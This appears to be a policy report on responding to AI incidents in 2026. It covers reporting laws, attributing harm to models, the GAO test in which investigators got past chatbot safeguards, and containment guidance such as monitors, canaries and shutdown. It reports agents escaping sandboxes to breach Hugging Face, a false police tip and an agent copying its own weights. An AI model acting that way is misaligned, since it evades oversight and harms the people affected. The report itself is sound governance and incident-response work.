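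In October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, including the visa applications and a false tip that a model had sent to the Philadelphia police in July.

| Incident | Event | Developer found out | Government told | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8–13 July; warning signs from May | 19–20 July | EU AI Office, date not known | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July |
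| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Government review 10 November |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Probably about 23 July | Not known | 30 July |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | Not known | By Anthropic, date not known | October |
| Anthropic, police tip | July | Late September | Early October | October |

Google and Meta also disclosed incidents. The Mitiga executive's count of roughly 30 accounts does not show how long each company took to discover or report its incidents, so it cannot show whether a legal deadline would have helped.

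### What the law requires

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring developers to report a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three states define the term identically. New York's amended law therefore no longer uses the separate threshold its legislature passed in 2025.

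The definition has four parts, three of which require actual harm: someone tampers with or steals model weights and a person is injured or killed, a developer loses control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk materialises. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

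The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these incidents by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice specifies how many days providers have to report. The table's information on fines comes from Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, and its New York deadlines come from National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

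| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | DIGIT office, Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours in the most urgent cases | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
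| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident, graded by type | AI Office | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None of its own | Voluntary; signatories use it to show compliance |
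| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Substantial cyber incident at a covered company | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Subpoena, then a civil suit | Binding only once CISA's final rule takes effect; CISA had postponed the rule to May 2026 |

The federal cyber law requires the company that suffers an attack to report it. Even with a final rule in force, and assuming Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, its July report would have described an intrusion by an unknown AI agent, and the law would not have directed CISA to contact OpenAI.

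The Hugging Face breach also exposed gaps in the AI laws. It injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars, so under the state definition only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because the agents may have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything from OpenAI, and because the link to a future catastrophe was weak. GovAI reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law required this, but that it may not cover future incidents.

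The Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but no federal statute requires this. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would address serious-incident reporting, according to *FRONTIER Act AI incident management*, a blog post by the software vendor RadarFirst.

### A duty based on what the developer has claimed

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes requiring AI developers to report some events even if no one has been hurt. A developer would write a national security case before releasing a frontier model. This is a type of safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone without cyber expertise attack an electricity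 substation, and cite test results as evidence. It would then have to report "any event which weakens a claim" in the case.

Suppose the developer discovers that a customer has used the model to plan such an attack. The discovery contradicts the claim, so staff know they have to report it even if the attack never takes place. Ortega compares this with a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An engineer with no knowledge of water systems might struggle to judge whether a planned attack on a treatment plant could plausibly do so. A list of claims written in advance would help staff decide more quickly.

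The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. It would report through a telephone line or monitored mailbox open at all hours, and use a short form to describe what had happened, its effects and what the developer had done about them. The agency would coordinate containment if necessary. It could later investigate the cause, with access to the model and the relevant records, and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

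In Ortega's worked example, a developer finds that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer had claimed in its security case that the model's safeguards could withstand such manipulation. It calls the agency within six hours, and the agency warns the grid before the attack succeeds. Twenty days after the first call, investigators begin to look for the cause. They trace the failure to a new way of bypassing a safety filter, and the agency requires other developers to test for it.

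Ortega borrows both the reporting deadline and the inclusion of near-misses from other industries. US nuclear plants must notify their regulator of an incident within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. In 2024, one plant reported that a secondary containment barrier had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill.

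These precedents support rapid notice better than they support Ortega's trigger. A nuclear regulator can list the pumps and barriers whose failure matters, but people may disagree about whether an event "weakens" a claim about an AI model. Ortega does not settle the standard of evidence. He also acknowledges that the scheme rewards developers for claiming as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer reports. To counter this, he suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The proposal covers only models already released to the public and leaves open how to treat open-weight models.

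### Which duty would have brought earlier notice

Because of that last limit, Ortega's scheme as written would not have covered the internal research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident. A duty to report harm to outsiders would not have helped much either, because OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible and told the public the next day. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, the EU code's five days on 25 July, and California's 15 days on 4 August.

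Earlier notice would have required a reporting duty that covered near-misses and internal testing, as GovAI recommends. If OpenAI had written a security case claiming that agents in its test environment could not reach the internet, the evidence its staff saw in late May would have contradicted that claim. A 24-hour deadline would then have required a report about six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Even if staff had dismissed that evidence, the takeover they found on 5 July would still have required a report by 6 July, five days before the breach.

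Notifying officials might not have been enough to prevent it. As The Future Society, a policy organisation, puts it, "reporting is not response". OpenAI already knew about the takeover when it restarted the tests on 7 July. Officials would have had to see a danger that OpenAI's own responders had missed, and then persuade or order the company to wait.

A deadline would have helped more in the Medicare incident. OpenAI learned of it sometime in August, so a 24-hour deadline would have put the notice between 2 August and 1 September, 9 to 39 days earlier than it came. A 72-hour deadline would have brought it 7 to 37 days earlier, while California's 15-day deadline might not have brought it any earlier. The duty would also have had to name an Australian recipient, since a report to Californian or EU authorities would not necessarily have reached the Australian government.

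A reporting deadline could not have shortened the time OpenAI took to discover the access, which was at least 44 of the 84 days and perhaps as many as 74. Detection also accounted for most of the delay before the police tip. Anthropic took about two months to detect the incident, then told the police within days or at most a couple of weeks.

Governments could shorten that delay by requiring developers to monitor their agents and review the logs promptly. GovAI also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and making agents easier to trace to whoever runs them. If a label had reliably identified the agents' traffic as OpenAI's, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI on about 11 July, eight days before OpenAI began the investigation that led it to the breach. However, the label would have had to survive deliberate rerouting, because the agents relayed their traffic through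 an account on another service.

### Over-reporting, secrecy and legal exposure

Developers object that broad duties and short deadlines would produce many poor reports. The Frontier Model Forum's presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. It also warns that companies may voluntarily share less information about threats if sharing it can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum represents the companies that would have to file the reports, but its concern about time for analysis is reasonable, since OpenAI needed weeks to reconstruct what its agents had done.

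A short notice followed by a fuller report would largely meet that objection. Arnold and Llerena suggest this for cases where rapid reporting would interfere with stopping an attack. They would give developers more time to report most events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, and keep rapid reporting for a small number of severe incidents. But responders did not recognise how severe the July incident was until it was over. Ortega's 24-hour deadline is therefore safer, provided the first notice can be a few lines long and the developer can correct it later without penalty.

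About 30 accounts in four months from four companies is roughly two a week, which seems manageable. But near-misses would add many more, since agents probably test the limits of their sandboxes far more often than they get out. An agency could ask for immediate notice when an agent crosses a boundary and a monthly summary of failed attempts.

A useful report may describe an unpatched flaw or a way around a model's safeguards, which an attacker could exploit if the report became public. But if the agency keeps everything secret, other developers may repeat the same mistake. Anthropic seems to have found its own breaches only after OpenAI published, which suggests that even a brief public account can prompt useful checks. Confidentiality rules can also keep reports from the officials who need them. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws limit how much states may share of developers' assessments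 of their own internal model use, even though federal agencies would lead on most national security threats.

Legal exposure may be the strongest reason for a company to stay quiet. Hoefer observes that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer would want. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes protecting companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI would test such protections in a pilot. The federal cyber law already prevents litigants from using an incident report to CISA as evidence. In Europe, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this protects companies less than the federal law does.

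Any such protection should cover the report and leave the underlying conduct open to investigation. Otherwise a careless developer could escape responsibility by reporting an incident. Australia has not yet decided what the protection should cover. Its review of the Medicare incident recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near-misses, and considering criminal penalties for serious misconduct. The government announced on 10 November that it would make rapid notification mandatory, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the announcement did not mention limits on how officials could use the reports. Without such limits, a developer that finds an incident nobody else has noticed might decide it is safer not to report it.

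## Establishing whether a model caused the harm and how severe it is

The people who first report an incident can usually describe the damage but only guess at the cause. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed its breach before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Victims, developers and police each hold part of the evidence, so officials will probably have to act without all of it.

### Four questions and the evidence for each

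Investigators need to know whether a model was involved, which model it was, whether a person directed it, and how much it added to what that person could have done alone. They may be able to answer some of these questions but not others. For example, they could be sure that a model wrote a piece of malware without knowing who asked for it.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who holds it | Main weakness |
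|---|---|---|---|
| Was a model involved? | Network traces and server logs that show rapid, varied attempts | The victim and its internet or cloud provider | Ordinary automated tools are fast too |
| Which model? | Account records and logs of requests that match the attack | The developer, or a company that offers the model in its own product | Attackers can relay traffic or use stolen accounts |
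| Did a person direct it? | The agent's transcript; messages and files on seized devices | The developer or operator; the FBI after a seizure | The person may have given the order somewhere else |
| How much did it add? | The full conversation, set against the suspect's training, notes and earlier searches | The developer and the FBI | Nobody can repeat the crime without the model |

An attack looks more like the work of a model when the attacker fails, reads the error message and tries something more suitable a few seconds later, and does this thousands of times. Speed alone is poor evidence, because a simple script can try a million passwords in an hour. Hugging Face's record of the agents' actions was the kind of evidence that can show this adaptation, but Hugging Face could not identify the developer from it, and that information had to come from OpenAI.

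To find out whether a person directed an agent, investigators need the whole transcript of what the agent read, wrote and did. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, someone who read only the opening instructions would conclude that a person had ordered a cyberattack, although nobody had meant the models to affect a real company. In a prompt injection, someone who read only the opening instructions would likely conclude that nobody had ordered an attack, because those instructions look harmless and the attacker's command comes later. Transcripts often include the model's written reasoning, which can suggest a motive but does not always reliably explain why the model acted.

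The developer holds much of the evidence and has a stake in the result. It would benefit from a finding that a customer directed the attack, because the customer would then take most of the blame, and an attack without instructions points to a fault in the developer's product. Investigators can compare the developer's logs with the victim's and seek an explanation for any action that appears in only one. They need both sets of logs to do this, so they should ask both sides to preserve them before anyone has a theory of the cause.

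### Why open-weight models leave no developer log

A developer can log only the requests that pass through its servers, and requests to an open-weight model go to whatever machine the user runs it on. Download records may show who fetched the weights, but that could be many thousands of people, and they can pass copies to others.

The remaining evidence is on the machine that ran the model. An attacker who owns the machine can wipe it. If he rented it, the provider should at least have billing records, which may identify him or lead only to a stolen credit card. If police seize the machine before the weights are erased, they can compare them with those of published models. Further training changes the weights, so an altered copy will not match exactly, but specialists may still be able to tell which model it came from.

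On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source platform for AI agents, to automate break-ins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. They had used it since at least August against targets including banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies. Such software can usually work with either a commercial model over the internet or an open-weight model on the attacker's computer. Investigators would have to find out which kind of model the attackers used before they knew whether any developer had logs to search.

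### The November 2026 outages

Attribution is also difficult when there has been no attack. On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's 365 suite, which includes Outlook and Teams, failed for hours. *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide the next day, disrupting thousands of flights and about a million passengers. JPMorgan Chase's systems failed on Monday 16 November, and customers of several other large banks reported problems that week. On Tuesday, Apple, Marriott International and NSANet, the NSA's classified internal network, also had outages. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports an outage at United Airlines that delayed and cancelled flights.

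Officials first tried to reassure the public. "It's fine," President Trump told reporters in Manila. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that the failures were neither a cyberattack nor the coordinated action of a state, and that institutions were patching and upgrading old systems. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on Tuesday that he was 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack. The same day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said officials were not yet clear about the root cause of the ground stop.

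The Washington Sun gave a fuller explanation on 18 November. Citing three unnamed people, it reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that the outages came from rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. Stanciuc (2026) relays the story in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* and notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, gave Forlini (2026) a similar account of the NSA and bank failures for *'A failure of implementation'*.

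The mechanism is plausible. AI models find software flaws far faster than people did, and vendors publish patches for them. Google warned that week that attackers were using AI to study new patches, identify the flaws they fixed and build attacks on those flaws. Organisations therefore want to install a patch within hours, which leaves little time to test whether it breaks something else. Microsoft fixed 1,474 flaws in its October update, according to *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026), compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

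A plausible mechanism does not show that it caused each failure, and the evidence varies a good deal from case to case.

| Failure | Stated cause | Evidence of a link to AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A months-old defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads | None in Microsoft's account |
| FAA, 13 November | Cable and router work that flooded an older system with data | None in the official account |
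| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Warner's office and unnamed sources; Treasury Secretary Bessent implied it |
| NSANet, 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | Clayton linked it to patching on television |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | Apple did not say what the update was for |
| Marriott, 17 November | Unclear | Unclear |

The evidence is strongest for the NSA. Clayton said institutions were patching "because these vulnerabilities have been identified" and that this had happened at the NSA. Lichtenberg cites a Fox Business report that the flaws were in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, where researchers using AI had found serious bugs over the summer. The link is probable for JPMorgan. Asked about the bank outages on 22 November, Bessent said "JP Morgan went in" and compared the patching to a vaccine that leaves a sore arm. The Microsoft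 and FAA failures seem to have had other causes, though later findings could change the official accounts.

Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rates the Sun's central claim misleading because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had given other explanations. The rating is fair regarding the FAA but too harsh on the rest of the story. A patch can introduce a "software bug", and an agency can install an urgent patch during "scheduled maintenance", so those statements leave out why the work was being done but do not contradict the Sun.

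Some observers thought so many failures in a week had to share a cause. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggested a common vendor, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent very unlikely but could not rule it out. Nobody can calculate the odds of coincidence without knowing how often large systems fail in an ordinary week, and reporters look harder for outages once a few have made the news. Pressure to patch could also have raised the risk of failure at several organisations at once, without an attacker or shared fault.

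If patching did cause the NSA and bank failures, the harm was indirect, since models found the flaws and people then broke their own systems while trying to fix them. No published evidence shows a model taking a harmful action in any of the outages. But Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, said in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond the fact that patches had caused outages.

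### What officials should say early on

Engineers can have good grounds to doubt a cyberattack before they understand a failure, for example if the system fails as soon as they install an update and recovers when they remove it. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected to companies that said they did not know the cause but knew it was not a cyberattack, asking, "And if you don't know, how do you know it's not a cyberattack?" His objection is slightly overstated, but companies should give their evidence when they deny an attack, because the public cannot judge the denial without it.

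Mullin's 98 per cent had this fault. It sounded precise, but he did not explain how he had reached it. It also covered several unrelated systems, at least one of which Duffy could not yet explain. Officials attributed the ground stop in turn to a copper wire, a vendor, an overloaded network, a router and data integrity. Each explanation may have been an honest report of what engineers thought at the time. Officials could have lost less trust by presenting them as provisional.

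Clayton's wording to a House committee on 18 November was better. "Based on what we know today," he said, these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes. This limited the claim to what was known that day and left room to correct it. A list of the failures that investigators had examined, with the evidence for each, would have improved the statement further.

Calling an incident "not a cyberattack" also leaves open whether AI was involved, which is what people were asking. An agent can wreck a system it has permission to use without anyone outside the organisation being involved. Officials should address the two possibilities separately. They should also avoid denials that cover a whole week, because real attacks continued throughout. JPMorgan said that hackers had attacked some of its outside vendors, but that this was unrelated to its outage. Soon afterwards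 an intruder got into part of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* also mentions recent breaches at the CIA and the FBI.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

On the day Clayton testified, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published evidence from an investigation in which its staff posed as ordinary users in spring 2026 and tried to get attack plans from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans hearings on AI safety.

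GAO chose the four most-used platforms and randomly assigned two to each of two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to do economic damage. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that GAO used the consumer versions available that spring, such as Claude 4 and the GPT-5 series. At some point, safeguards on all four platforms refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and obtained usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which plan.

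GAO investigators checked the results by consulting outside experts, doing their own research and visiting the sites. They judged the plans largely viable, meaning that a person could probably carry them out. They did not test every step, and some details were wrong. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event.

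The companies did not deny that their safeguards had failed. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from its system, and said it relies on layers of protection because any single one can fail. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had improved its safeguards since the test and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which refused more often, though nobody outside OpenAI has verified that result.

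The test's one success per platform is good evidence that safeguards failed, but it does not show how often they fail. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh describes one company's review of more than 300 prompts, which found that about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got redirections towards something safer.

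It also does not measure uplift, the difference between plans made with a chatbot and plans made without one. To measure that, GAO would have needed a second group with the same skills, task and time who could search the internet but not use a chatbot. Anthropic raised this objection, and GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work. GAO nevertheless says in its summary that the platforms produced plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO measured the hours, but the weeks and months are an estimate because there was no comparison group.

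MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO's report did not consistently separate these. The chatbots' contribution could be small if the professional investigators supplied the parts a novice would get wrong, or large if the chatbots found and organised in an afternoon what an amateur would never have found. GAO says the information was not new, but someone who cannot assemble public information may still gain a lot from a tool that does it for them.

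Investigators of a real attack would face the same difficulty and could not run the missing comparison. Detectives could look for a point in the suspect's conversation with the model where he was stuck, and check whether the model's answer got him past it. But they might not find the conversation on his computer. Two of the platforms in GAO's test removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. A developer that deletes dangerous text from a user's account should therefore keep a sealed copy.

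### Combining evidence when each piece is uncertain

Officials seldom get proof in the first days, so they have to update their judgement as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. An analyst starts with a probability for each explanation (the prior), multiplies it by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true (the likelihood), and scales the results to add up to 100%.

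In a hypothetical case, an attack is disabling the servers of several hospital groups. Investigators start with a 10% probability that an AI agent is acting without instructions, 30% that a person is directing a model and 60% that no model is involved. They then find that the attacker adapts to each failure within seconds. They estimate the probability of this behavior at 0.6 for an uninstructed agent, 0.4 for a directed model and 0.05 for an attack without a model. Multiplying each starting probability by the corresponding estimate gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.03. Dividing these by their sum, 0.21, gives updated probabilities of about 29% for an uninstructed agent, 57% for a directed model and 14% for no model.

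A developer then finds logs that match the attack but contain no human instruction to carry it out. The investigators estimate that the probability of finding such logs would be 0.7 under the first explanation, 0.05 under the second and 0.01 under the third.

| Explanation | At the start | After machine-speed activity | After the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed agent | 10% | 29% | 87% |
| Model directed by a person | 30% | 57% | 12% |
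| No model | 60% | 14% | 1% |

What officials should do at each stage depends on how likely each explanation is and how much harm a mistake would do. At the start, they should take steps that help under all three explanations, such as supporting the hospitals, saving network traces and asking the leading developers not to delete any logs, but they don't yet have grounds to blame AI publicly.

After the second stage, there is an 86% chance that a model was involved, but nobody knows which one. That justifies asking every large developer to search for matching activity, suspend any account that matches and pause its own riskiest cyber tests for a day or two. Such a short pause would cause little disruption, so a 29% chance that an agent acted without instructions is enough to justify it. The FBI should concentrate on looking for a person responsible, since that is now the most likely explanation.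 Officials should still not accuse a company or a foreign state, because a wrong guess could push them towards the opposite of the right policy, as players in RAND's games found.

At 87% confidence, officials have good reason to want to stop every agent running on the same weights, including those that have done nothing wrong so far. They can tell the public what they believe and how confident they are. The FBI should keep looking for a person, since a 12% chance that an attacker is still at large is too high to ignore. Penalties and other measures that are hard to reverse should wait until someone independent has checked the logs.

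The final figure depends heavily on the assumed 0.05 chance that a person directed the model and left no instruction in the logs. If that person could have hidden commands in a web page, or if the developer's records have gaps, 0.3 might be more realistic. The calculation then gives about 54% for an uninstructed agent and 46% for a directed one. The logs will also show fast activity, but investigators have to avoid counting it again because the first update already included it. If the attacker ran an open-weight model, investigators may never get the logs, and the estimate stays at 29%, 57% and 14% until somebody seizes a machine.

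### The six-level severity scale

Officials also have to judge how severe an incident is, partly to decide how many agencies to involve. The government rates cyber incidents on a six-level scale, which CISA included in its December 2024 draft of a new national response plan. The descriptions below are based on *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews).

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
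|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Expected to have a measurable impact on, for example, national security, public safety or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant consequences expected |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives |

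Under the draft, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would run the federal response to a major incident.

The scale ranks incidents by their consequences, which makes sense for allocating help, because a hospital without working servers needs the same assistance whatever disabled them. But most of the levels also depend on a forecast, and the forecast depends on the cause. A failed patch usually does its damage once, and engineers can remove it, whereas an AI agent may move to new targets while responders are still repairing the first, and other copies of the same model may behave in the same way. Two incidents with identical damage on the first morning could therefore belong at different levels, but the six definitions include no facts about a model that would help responders tell them apart.

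Judged by visible damage, the agent that the engineer discovered in the earlier example, which had copied its own weights to a rented server and harmed no one, would rate white or green, even though its discovery could be the last chance to respond easily. The scale doesn't cover biological misuse if the person only asked a chatbot for advice, because no computer system was harmed.

Responders could keep the colours and add a few facts beside them, such as whether the model is still running, whether anyone outside the developer has its weights, and how confident investigators are that a person directed it. The copied agent would stay green for damage, but the duty officer would see that it was still running on a server the developer did not control.

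## Containing a cyber incident

The US government already has a procedure for limiting harm that spreads through computer networks. Officials designed it with human intruders in mind. In an AI incident, they would have to use it while also dealing with the model.

### The federal procedure for a major cyberattack

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama signed in July 2016, divides the federal response among three lead agencies. The FBI investigates, gathers evidence and tries to disrupt whoever is behind the attack (threat response). CISA helps victims find the intruder, fix the vulnerability and restore their systems (asset response). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence pools what the intelligence agencies know. The victim is responsible for keeping services running and informing customers. CISA's account of the national plan calls these the four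 "lines of effort".

A victim can call either the FBI or CISA, because whichever agency hears first has to tell the others. Officials then rate the incident on the six-level severity scale. An incident at level 3 (orange) or above counts as "significant", and the National Security Council or its Cyber Response Group can set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to handle it. The three leads join, along with the department responsible for the affected sector, such as Health and Human Services for hospitals or the Treasury for banks. Companies can also take part, which is a useful precedent for including an AI developer. The White House first invited private firms into such a group in 2021, after hackers exploited Microsoft's Exchange e-mail software.

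The group sets priorities and tries to keep agencies from working against each other, but it has no powers of its own. If the FBI and CISA disagree about what to do with a server, they have to settle it between themselves or take the dispute to the White House.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 sets out procedures for carrying out the directive. CISA (2023) scheduled a new version for the end of 2024, but that December it published only a draft, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), with a notice that the text does not represent the government's final position. The comment period closed in February 2025, and Matthews still described the update as a draft in November 2026. Responders are therefore probably still using a plan that predates any AI model they would have to stop.

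CISA's emergency directives bind civilian federal agencies, but a hospital, a bank or an AI developer can turn down its help. CISA can subpoena an internet provider to identify the owner of a vulnerable system in critical infrastructure, so that it can warn them. Otherwise it mostly has to ask, whether it wants a developer to stop an agent, a cloud company to freeze a rented server, or a payment processor to disconnect from its banks.

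The FBI has a stronger tool because it can ask a judge for a warrant. In April 2021 a court let it delete backdoors that hackers had left on hundreds of private computers running Microsoft Exchange without first asking the owners. A similar warrant might let it remove an AI agent's programs from machines in the United States, but not abroad. The government would have to rely on other laws to compel the developer to act.

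### What changes when a model is the source

In an ordinary intrusion, responders usually start by disconnecting the infected machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop warned this may not stop an agent, because it can reach many tools and connected services. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle invoices. The model runs in the developer's data centre, while the harness, the program that carries out the model's commands, runs on a server the company rents. The agent holds digital keys to the company's e-mail, bank account and software. If it has started a second agent elsewhere, that agent can still use those keys after the company unplugs the rented server.

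Responders therefore need the developer to suspend the account, the company or its cloud provider to stop the harness, and each service that issued a key to revoke it. Three or more organisations may have to act within minutes of each other, and they may never have worked together. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists how to divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as an open question.

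Saul (2026), who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, reports in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that AI systems create service accounts, access tokens and links between agents that never appear in the inventories response teams rely on. A team can't revoke access it doesn't know about. If it discovers such access and revokes it in a hurry, it may not know which service will stop working.

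Saul also describes customers who improvise containment during an incident and do more damage than the attacker. Some shut down an agent and corrupt the records of systems that depended on it. Others go back to an earlier model and break the services built on the newer one. He gives no figures for how often this happens, but his remedy takes little enough effort to be worthwhile anyway. For each AI component, an organisation should write down the ways to stop it, how each would disrupt the business, and who has the authority to accept that disruption.

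The developer also has to check other agents running on the same weights, even if they have shown no harmful behavior. Workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. That is a good reason to let software stop a suspect agent automatically, since a false alarm interrupts only one task. Pausing every similar agent could disrupt service for thousands of customers, so a person should usually make that decision.

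Responders should save the evidence before they rebuild anything. They can freeze a rented server and copy its memory instead of deleting it, which would destroy the agent's working files. Investigators may not be able to reproduce the incident later, because a model may respond differently even under the same conditions.

### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the guidance that defined a control incident, is also the closest thing to a federal containment manual for developers. It sets out ten practices in five stages. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA was thinking especially of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

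Two practices concern preparation. Under practice 1, developers give an agent access only to what its task requires, run it on infrastructure they discard afterwards, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, if possible only to a short list of approved addresses. They should expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently, and pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights. Practice 2 covers staff and organisation, including drills, outside auditors, a way for third parties to report problems, and a risk assessment that senior leaders accept before a run starts. It also calls for severity scores, but the agencies left work on those for later, so for now developers may rate similar incidents differently.

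Under the detection practices, developers should monitor the model's output and written reasoning, the harness, the machine and the network (practice 3), and protect the monitors (practice 4). They can plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes outside its limits. They should also assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the software that reads it.

Practices 5 and 6 apply once an incident begins. Practice 5 is to preserve the model weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment and the logs, including records of actions that the controls rejected. People verify the key facts, and investigators cross-check them with a model from a different family, which is less likely to share the fault. Practice 6 is to shut down the affected agent automatically, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials it reached, rebuild compromised environments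 and remove any backdoors or hidden message channels. The agencies also want shutdown rules for cases where a monitor fails or is tampered with.

Practice 7 sets the conditions for a restart. The developer rebuilds from verified copies of the weights, harness and tools, and patches or reports the flaws that the agent exploited. It checks that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work. It then verifies that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them. Finally, it records the decision to restart and the risk it has accepted.

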